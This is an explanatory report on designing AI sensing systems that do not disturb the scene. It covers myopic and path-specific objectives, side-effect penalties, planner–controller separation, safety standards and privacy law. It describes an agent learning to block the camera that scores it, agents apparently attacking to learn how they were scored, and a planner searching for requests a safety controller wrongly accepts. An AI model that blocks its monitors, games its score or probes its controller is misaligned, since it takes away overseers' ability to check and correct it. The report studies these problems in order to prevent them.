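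The paper's measure of "epistemic effort" doesn't help with that choice, because it describes the information a task requires but not the damage that getting it might cause. For example, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, found that a July attack by AI agents seemed to be mainly an effort to understand how they were being scored.

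The rule would be more useful for sensing if it classified external tools by their effects, so that a robot would try looking from another angle before turning the box over.

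## Training objectives that do not reward changing the scene

A robot will look at a box from another angle before turning it over only if its design favours looking. The training objective can provide part of this preference. Developers can limit how far into the future the score counts results, train on recordings, compute the score as if the system had left the scene alone, or subtract a penalty for disturbing the scene.

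### Scoring one look at a time

A myopic objective can protect a scene from change by rewarding a sensing component only for the information from its next observation, not for making later observations easier.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated agent that could block a camera. The agent moves on a grid with two blocks and a hole, and its task is to push one block into the hole. It receives a reward of 1 for each block it puts in the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes a block into the camera's line of sight, it can put both blocks in the hole, and the reward for the second block offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps. Agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, but agents trained one step at a time did not.

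A myopic robot, which scores only its next move, can miss a useful view that takes two moves to reach. Suppose a robot in a narrow aisle has to back out, which shows it nothing new, before it can drive round a shelf and gain 1 bit of information. Its score is the number of bits gained minus 0.1 for each move. The two moves together score 0.8, but backing out alone scores −0.1 and staying put scores 0, so a myopic robot stays in the aisle.

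Farquhar, Varma and colleagues fill this gap with approval from an overseer, who estimates how useful each action will be later:

score = r(immediate) + r(approval).

If the overseer thinks backing out is worth 0.5, the move scores 0.4 and the robot learns to make it. The overseer has to judge the move without seeing how it turns out. In a separate text-based task, the researchers computed approval by letting a frozen model finish the job and scoring the result, and multi-step cheating came back. In the camera test, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well when the overseer's estimates were very noisy, but some horizons still let it finish the task without blocking the camera.

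A robot trained this way won't learn a clever search if its overseer can't see why it would help. Partly for that reason, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring first.

Myopia also does not discourage a disturbance that earns its whole reward on the same step, such as a push that knocks over a cup and uncovers a label. Its effect also depends heavily on what counts as a step. In the doorway example, ten steps of following a person incur a penalty of 10 units, and ten steps of blocking the doorway incur 4.8. If the robot could choose "drive to the doorway and wait" as a single ten-step command, that command would get the better myopic score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues recommend steps too small for any one of them to do unacceptable harm, but they concede that this may be a severe restriction for very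 capable systems.

Selection can also undo the protection. Krueger and colleagues found that copying the best of many short-sighted learners can restore the long-term incentive. Developers choosing between camera controllers could avoid this by testing every controller from the same set of starting situations and comparing a single look from each, so that no controller starts from a better position because of its earlier actions.

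### Training on recordings

A system that trains on replayed footage, as EyeRobot's camera did, can't change the scene during training. Developers can therefore reward results as far in the future as they like, and choose among thousands of runs, without ever rewarding the system for disturbing the scene. A camera can then learn long searches that a score based only on immediate results would discourage.

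The guarantee holds only if developers replay the same events for every candidate view. They might instead log what an earlier robot did and what it saw next, then train a new robot to prefer the actions that led to low uncertainty. If the earlier robot sometimes blocked the doorway, the log will contain a penalty of 0.2 per step while it stood there and 1 per step while it followed the person. The new robot can't alter the log, but it can learn from it that blocking doorways results in a lower penalty.

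Simulators can fail in the same way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that training in a simulator gives a system no incentive to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. If simulated people keep to fixed routes and pass straight through the robot, it can't learn to obstruct them, just as it couldn't from a recording. But if they stop at obstacles, the robot can learn to stop them by getting in their way.

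Training on replays gives a policy no reason to disturb the scene after deployment, or to avoid disturbing it. The incentive to disturb the scene can return if developers continue training on the live robot or keep whichever version does best in the field. Krueger and colleagues describe offline training as a common way to hide such incentives, but call it "potentially brittle" when practitioners don't know what could reveal them.

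Recordings also limit what a system can learn. A robot trained on footage of a closed drawer, for example, can't learn from it what it would find by opening the drawer.

### Leaving one effect out of the score

A robot that must learn while moving among people needs a score that works even when its actions affect them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the part of the score that depends on the system's influence over a protected variable. They call such a variable "delicate", meaning that its proper value is hard to specify and manipulating it can easily cause harm. Their examples include people's political beliefs. For a tracking robot, the delicate variable could be the movements of the person being tracked.

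Let Z be the protected variable, a the action under consideration, ā a default action, and π the policy the system expects to follow afterwards. Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, the path-specific objective is

E[U(π, a, Z_ā)],

where U is the ordinary total score and Z_ā is how the protected variable would have evolved after the default action. Everything else responds to a as usual.

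In the doorway example, let the default be that the robot stays at its charging point, and suppose the person would then have left the room on the third step. If the robot goes to the doorway instead, its penalty is 3 units on the first step and 0.2 on the second, as before. From the third step, the calculation assumes the person walks out as though nothing were in the way. If the robot stays in the doorway and loses sight of the person, the penalty is 3 units per step, or 24 over the remaining eight steps.

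| Plan over ten steps | Ordinary cost | Path-specific cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the person | 10 | 10 |
| Block the doorway | 4.8 | 27.2 |

The table assumes that following doesn't change the person's route. Under the path-specific score, the robot follows.

The robot may still take advantage of changes it didn't set out to cause. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt built a small test in which an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, while an agent with the path-specific score takes the long path. When they made this second agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. Similarly, if a colleague closed the office door, the tracking robot could use the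 fact that the person was inside.

Z_ā has to be estimated, and the most principled way is to simulate the office with the robot following a trusted default policy. A rougher way is to use a rule for how people usually move, perhaps derived from footage. The crudest is to assume that Z stays as it is, which would work badly for a tracking robot because a person who never moves is easy to track from almost anywhere. Whichever method is used, the estimate must not depend on the robot's current choice, or the incentive to change the scene returns.

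Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also reran the simulated recommender in which context swapping had failed, with users' interests as the protected variable. They applied the path-specific score to the step that chooses which recommenders to copy. All three ways of estimating Z_ā slowed the drift in users' interests, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The method can therefore address selection among learners, which a myopic update rule does not. But interests still drifted, as they did in this simulation even under random recommendations.

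The main caveat is that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the protected variable is "stable", meaning that unmotivated behaviour, such as stopping in a doorway for the view, is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that stability is hard to prove.

The method also needs a causal model that specifies the relevant variables, which of them affect which, and what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine what would have happened. The robot's position affects its view directly and also affects where the person goes. No experiment can put the robot in the doorway while the person follows the route they would have taken without it there, but an accurate simulator can. Developers also have to choose which variable to protect, which is an ethical decision, and observe that variable at least in part.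 A person's location is easier to observe than their beliefs.

### Charging for disturbance

None of these objectives discourages a robot from breaking something that doesn't affect its score. A side-effect penalty does, by subtracting a charge for changing the world:

score = R − β · d(s, s′).

Here R is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d is the distance between the two states, and β is the weight on that distance.

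Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure distance by the options the system has lost. Let c(x,y) be 1 if the system can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. (Another version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) With N possible states, relative reachability is

d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σ_y max(c(s′,y) − c(s,y), 0).

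Simpler measures depend only on whether the system could return to the baseline state, so they penalize breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

Suppose a robot has to read a label behind an empty carton and a full cup of coffee. The carton can be in four positions and the coffee can be in the cup or spilled, so there are eight states, all reachable at first. Pushing the carton aside would wedge it harmlessly in a corner, where the robot can't get it out. That makes six of the eight states unreachable, so d is 6/8, or 0.75. Pushing the cup aside would spill the coffee, which makes four states unreachable, so d is 0.5. Either push uncovers the label, which is worth 2 points, and doing nothing scores 0.

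| β | Wedge the carton | Spill the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −1.75 | −0.5 |

At β = 1, the penalty is too weak to stop the robot from spilling the coffee. At β = 3, it rules out only the harmless push, and at β = 5 it rules out both pushes. No value of β rules out only the harmful push, because the measure counts every lost state equally and pushing the carton loses more states than spilling the coffee.

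Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. If each state with the coffee still in the cup counted nine times as much as each state with it spilled, the distance for spilling would rise to 0.9, while the carton's would stay at 0.75. A β of 2.5 would then permit only the harmless push. But someone would have to indicate that the coffee matters, and a general penalty is appealing because it spares people from listing everything that matters.

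Attainable utility preservation measures how an action changes the system's ability to do other jobs. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty as

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|,

where Qᵢ is the best score the system could still get on job i, and ∅ means doing nothing. They divide this by the total it could get after doing nothing, then multiply by a weight, λ, which plays the part of β. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise a system could avoid being shut down at no charge, since staying on leaves it better able to do almost anything.

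The other jobs can be random. In small gridworlds, Turner and colleagues generated 30 random reward functions for each trial, but as few as five were enough. They take this as evidence that the ability to do one job tends to correlate with the ability to do others. The weight, λ, mattered more. With a low λ, the agent pushed a crate into a corner and couldn't get it back out. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it the chance to do any other job, so the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, which is negative.

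### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can create new problems, including the one the penalty was supposed to prevent.

| Baseline | Result in the gridworlds | Possible result for a sensing robot |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a person can eat it | It stops people from moving things |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a belt for a reward, then puts it back to break | It closes a drawer after looking inside, but may also undo a helpful change |
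| The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent avoids both mistakes | It has no reason to close a drawer it has opened |

The starting-state baseline is a particularly bad choice for a camera among people, because it rewards freezing the scene. The last baseline, stepwise inaction, did best. Turner and colleagues introduced it. Their full method avoided side effects in all five of their gridworlds, while each version with a different baseline or a penalty only for losses failed at least one. Krakovna and colleagues then adopted a variant and found that relative reachability and attainable utility both did well with it on the sushi test, the vase test, and a test with a box that the agent could push into a corner.

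"Doing nothing" can also be the wrong baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. For a drone with a camera, the baseline should presumably be hovering rather than switching off the motors.

These results give little guidance on how to set the weight in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each gridworld, and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The designers of a warehouse robot have no such measure. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the system does something useful. But in the coffee example with equal weights, the robot's first action as β fell below 4 would be to spill the coffee.

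Both sets of gridworlds were tiny, and exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical for a real room. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) report that agents in larger simulations avoided many side effects by preserving their ability to do a single random job, with modest overhead.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the problem of choosing the weight. They replace the random jobs with any set of overseers that give numerical scores, such as small models or safety checks, and add up how far each score for an action differs from its score for a cautious fallback action. They then adjust the weight during use:

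λ(next) = λ + η(ℓ − α).

ℓ is the harm observed after the last action, from 0 to 1; α is the rate of harm the developers will accept; and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 1 and α = 0.02, one broken cup raises λ by 0.98, and 49 harmless actions bring it back down. If a high enough λ makes the system safe, the long-run average harm stays at or below α whatever situations arise. In a set of text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward, and the violation rate came close to the chosen target.

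This would suit a robot that occasionally nudges things out of place. It is less suitable for rare and irreversible damage, because the weight rises only after something has gone wrong. It also depends on someone noticing the harm. If a drone frightened a bear but the bear showed no outward sign, the drone would record ℓ = 0 and then operate slightly less cautiously.

### What a component that only selects stored data needs

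A model that crops stored photographs needs none of these designs to protect the scene, because it already trains on recordings. The scene matches the baseline whichever crop the model chooses, so a side-effect penalty is always zero. A path-specific score would equal the ordinary score, because the protected variable evolves the same way after every choice.

Myopic scoring, which rewards each crop only for its immediate result, would be unnecessary and counterproductive here. A model may need a wide crop to find the right shelf before a narrow one can show the label, and planning several crops ahead can't lead it to rearrange the shelf, because the crops come from a stored image. Rewarding the evidence in each crop can still make the answers more accurate, but it doesn't make the scene safer.

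Training can reward changing the scene if the system's selection of frames affects later footage and developers score that footage. Suppose a security system picks which stored frames to show to guards. The guards act on what they see, and people in the building adapt to the guards. If developers keep the version that leaves the fewest unexplained events the following month, they could select one whose frames led guards to close off corridors. Testing every version on the same archived footage would remove that advantage.

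## Limits on what a sensing component can move, touch or reach

Limits on what a sensing component can physically do apply whether or not its training objective gives it an incentive to disturb the scene. A camera bolted to a wall, for example, can't block a doorway. These limits help because developers may overlook such an incentive, and a component may disturb a scene even without one.

### Five levels of reach

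Li and colleagues describe many ways to control what a system observes, from changing the viewpoint or the camera settings to travelling through a scene and handling objects. The table orders similar options by physical reach, and each level also allows everything above it.

| What the component may do | Evidence it gives up | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Process recordings | Anything the camera missed | Recording people; bad decisions based on the output |
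| Adjust camera settings | Anything hidden or out of frame | Enlarging private details; pictures that supervisors can't read |
| Turn the camera between fixed stops | Far sides and undersides | Looking away from something important; people reacting to the camera |
| Travel within a set area | Anything visible only from outside the area or after contact | Collisions and blocked paths |
| Touch things with limited force | Anything that takes a harder push | Spills, toppled objects and pressed buttons |

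At the first level, a camera records on a fixed schedule and sends its files over a one-way link to a separate computer. The component can read the files there but can't send commands to the camera. Coverage can still be good. For example, EyeRobot's camera could have covered the arm's whole workspace by alternating between two fixed directions. But if the label on a box were blurred, the component couldn't get a sharper picture, and the box might have left the warehouse by the time the component read the recording.

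A component that can adjust a camera's exposure, focus and zoom can correct a blurred picture while the object is still in view. It should not control lamps or flashes, because they change the scene. Supervisors may need a second camera with fixed settings, since the exposure that suits a model can look wrong to a person.

Mechanical stops can keep a turning camera from pointing at a staff room. Software can set the same limit and is easier to change, but a programming error can remove the limit. The international safety standard for industrial robots covers both methods (ISO, 2025).

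A robot can stay within its travel boundary and still block a doorway. Developers could keep the robot a metre back from every door and limit how long it may stand in a corridor. But they would lose any view available only from the doorway, which may be the only useful view of a small room.

A force limit restricts how hard a robot can push, but not the indirect effects of the push. For example, a robot needs very little force to press a button that starts a conveyor belt. Some of these effects are irreversible, so developers may want to forbid contact with certain objects.

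### The output of an isolated component

A component that only reads recordings can still affect the world through its output. In the earlier security example, the frames it selected led guards to close corridors, which changed what the cameras recorded later. A one-way link to the cameras wouldn't have prevented this, because the change came from the guards' actions.

A narrow output format limits what the component can communicate. If it may only name one of 64 parts of an image, each answer carries at most 6 bits. Four coordinates between 0 and 1,023 carry up to 40 bits. A page of free text can carry thousands of bits, which is enough to give instructions to other software or persuade a reader. The receiving program should reject any output outside the agreed format and not try to repair it.

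However, the format doesn't limit how much an answer matters, since a single bit can set off a fire alarm. Developers therefore also need to know whether the component's choices improve on something simpler, such as a fixed scan that shows guards one frame from each camera every ten minutes. If the fixed scan catches nearly as many incidents, the building's owner can do without the component. If it misses many more, guards could still receive some of its frames, so that the component could never hide a corridor from them completely.

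The same scan can help check how people use the output. Suppose a company randomly assigns half of its buildings to the fixed scan and half to the component. If guards close more corridors in the buildings with the component, its choices are probably affecting those buildings. Someone would still have to examine the closures, which might be justified if the component found real intruders.

### A planner that proposes and a controller that checks

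Once a component can move something, another part of the system has to enforce its limits. One arrangement lets a complex planner propose views but gives control of the motors to a separate, simpler program. For a robot arm with a camera, it could work like this:

1. The planner sends a request in a fixed format, giving a camera position, a top speed and the name of any object it wants to touch.
2. The controller rejects the request if the format is wrong or a value exceeds a limit.
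3. The controller checks the whole path for collisions, using its own map.
4. It moves the arm, and stops if a person comes too close or the contact force gets too high.
5. It returns either a picture or a short code that gives the reason for the refusal.

The planner can then be a large neural network that nobody fully understands, while engineers test the controller thoroughly. They should prevent the planner from changing the controller's rules, so that further training can't relax them.

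The controller also needs its own sensors. If it relied on the camera that the planner aims, the planner could point the camera away from a person, even by accident, and the controller would not detect them. A low-resolution depth sensor in a fixed position would be enough for many of these checks.

A series of moves can cause harm even if each move passes the checks. Ten short moves within the permitted area could leave a robot in front of a fire exit for an hour. The controller therefore has to track how long the robot has stayed in one place and how many objects it has moved, as well as check each request.

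Repeated requests are another weakness. Suppose the controller wrongly accepts one unsafe request in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. If the planner tries 1,000 different unsafe requests, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With a limit of ten attempts, the chance is about 1%. This can happen even if the planner doesn't intend to get round the controller, as long as it keeps searching for a request that the controller accepts. If developers reward the planner for accepted requests during training, it may also learn where the controller makes mistakes.

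The arrangement loses some evidence because a cautious controller treats unknown space as solid and rejects some views that would have been safe. The controller also protects only what its rules cover. If its map includes walls and people but not cups, it won't stop the arm from knocking over a cup. A side-effect penalty in the planner's objective could make the planner request such movements less often, but the controller wouldn't enforce the penalty.

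### Speed, distance and force near people

Robot makers already use limits of this kind to protect workers. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 includes safety requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, which ISO first developed in a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. Most of these requirements are now in the standard's second part, ISO 10218-2, which covers the complete installation. The first part avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a particular application can be validated as collaborative. For example, an arm might be acceptable with a small camera on its end but not with a knife.

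In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops before a person can reach it. A simplified version of the minimum distance is

S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + dₛ + C.

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes time tᵣ to react and time tₛ to stop, travels a distance dₛ while stopping, and needs a margin C for measurement errors.

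Take an arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4. It travels 0.1 metres while braking steadily. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second and the margin is 0.15 metres, the minimum distance is

1.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.1 metres.

At twice the speed and with the same braking, the arm needs about 2.1 metres. To get a close view of a box beside a worker, a robot may therefore have to approach slowly or wait until the worker leaves.

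Power and force limiting instead allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure anyone. If a moving mass m hits a body part that stays still and gives like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is roughly

F = v√(mk).

A mass of 2 kg and a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre give a force of 100 newtons at 0.5 metres per second and 50 newtons at 0.25 metres per second. These figures are illustrative, and real limits depend on which part of the body the robot might hit.

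Such limits do little to protect objects. A 0.4 kg cup of coffee on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.3 starts to slide under a steady push of about 1.2 newtons. A robot limited to 50 newtons could push it off the table and stay well within that limit. A robot that senses things by touching them therefore needs separate limits for the objects it might touch.

The standard is also limited to industrial workplaces that exclude the public, where the people present are working adults. ISO excludes airborne robots, consumer products and service robots in places the public can enter. The standard therefore doesn't cover a drone counting terns, and it probably doesn't cover the office robot in the doorway example.

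### European rules for machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, makes some of these limits legal requirements. Most of it applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers must follow the older Machinery Directive. There is no transitional period in which they can choose between the two, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. Some summaries still give the original date of 14 January, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed.

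The regulation sets three requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". If software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

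Another rule applies to control systems in general. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. The separate controller described above would be one way to comply, since the planner could keep learning while the controller's limits stayed the same.

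A manufacturer could also use machine learning in the controller itself, for example to recognise people. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess safety components that use machine learning and evolve their own behaviour. This gives manufacturers some reason to keep the controller simple.

It is unclear which sensing components the special rules cover. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and a camera policy that stops learning before sale might not qualify. The regulation excludes aircraft, although it can apply to machinery mounted on them. It also excludes machines that researchers build for temporary use in laboratories, and many of the robots in the experiments above would fall under this laboratory exclusion.

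In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the "Digital Omnibus on AI") changed the AI Act, the EU's general AI law, so that its high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machines. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves a gap. In its example, an AI braking system on a forklift fails to recognise a worker, and there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. The Machinery Regulation's recording rule should help here, at least if the braking system counts as self-evolving. But the regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's requirements on training data, so the criticism is partly right.

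However, the move from one law to the other may not be the main cause of the delay. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in other regulated products until 2 August 2028. The requirements would probably not have applied to machines before then anyway, and the move will add to the delay only if the Commission misses its deadline.

### Privacy rules for cameras that move

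A camera can harm people by recording them, even if it never touches anything. EU data-protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published guidelines on video devices in 2020. It recommends against systems with functions they don't need, such as unlimited camera movement and zoom, and says operators should switch off any that come with the camera. The UK's data-protection regulator has advised drone operators to use cameras that they can switch on and off and to restrict the field of view where possible.

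These recommendations support the same limits on zoom and turning, but for privacy reasons. A lens that turns towards a neighbour's window moves nothing in the room, so a side-effect penalty based on object positions would be zero. A physical stop or a mask over part of the picture would still protect the neighbour.

A robot also needs to detect people to avoid them. Its controller can do this with coarse distance readings that it deletes within seconds, while the high-resolution camera stays off until the robot reaches the shelf. The recording that the Machinery Regulation requires could then consist of distances and stop commands, with no pictures of people.

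### When a read-only request has effects

Software that searches the web or reads files also has a kind of pure sensing action. HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request web pages, assigns each request a method. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, call a method safe if it is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, while DELETE is unsafe even though repeating it has no further intended effect. The IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) lists which methods are safe.

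The definition concerns what the client asks for, which may differ from what the server does. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains that a server may still log a safe request or update its statistics. In a message to the HTTP working group, Nordstrom (2009) wrote that GET requests shouldn't have side effects but often do. A badly designed site might delete a record when someone follows a link. Browsers sometimes fetch pages in advance because safe requests shouldn't cause harm, so the record could disappear before anyone clicked.

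A safe request can also disclose information. For example, the address in a GET request might include a sentence from a confidential document. In *The HTTP QUERY Method*, Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) propose a safe method that includes content in the request for the server to process, which suits searches too long or complex for an address. Sending a photograph this way would carry the same privacy risk as the image searches described earlier.

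The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, lets a tool's developer label it read-only. The label applies to the whole tool and means that it doesn't modify its environment. Under the protocol, however, the label is only a hint, and applications should not trust it unless they trust the server that supplies it. A tool labelled read-only could still delete files, by mistake or by design.

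A label is useful for deciding which tools to offer a model or when to ask the user for permission. To enforce it, an operator has to restrict what the tool can reach. The operator can run the tool under an account without write permission, give it a copy of the files, and block every network address it doesn't need. Blocking network addresses matters most when the tool can run general code instead of only cropping images. Code running under an account without write permission can't delete a file, but with open network access it could still send the file to someone else.

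### Asking a person to approve each view

Human approval can catch harms that nobody wrote into the controller's rules. A person who sees a request to push a full cup knows it will probably spill. But approving every view takes a lot of time. Yildiz and Raja's simulated planner used 20 views for each object. At ten seconds per approval, 100 objects would take an operator more than five and a half hours, not counting the time the robot spent moving.

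Nearly all of the 2,000 requests would be harmless, and after the first few hundred the operator might approve them out of habit. Under the Machinery Regulation, designers are to avoid a machine-determined work rate and "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A job approving camera positions as fast as the robot proposed them would conflict with both principles.

It would be more practical to require the operator's approval only for contact. If one object in ten needed a push, the operator would make ten decisions, which would take less than two minutes at the same rate, or the operator could spend longer on each one. The controller would handle camera movements within limits the operator had approved at the start of the shift. If the operator didn't answer a request, the controller would refuse it.

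The operator has to know what the robot is about to do for these decisions to be useful. The European Union requires machines with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions, such as what they are going to do and why, to operators in a comprehensible way. For a push, the screen could show the gripper's path, everything near it, and any camera position that might provide the same evidence without contact.

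The operator may still see only what the robot's camera shows. If a book hides a cup, a request to push the book will look harmless on the screen. A second camera above the table would probably help the operator more than extra time to decide.
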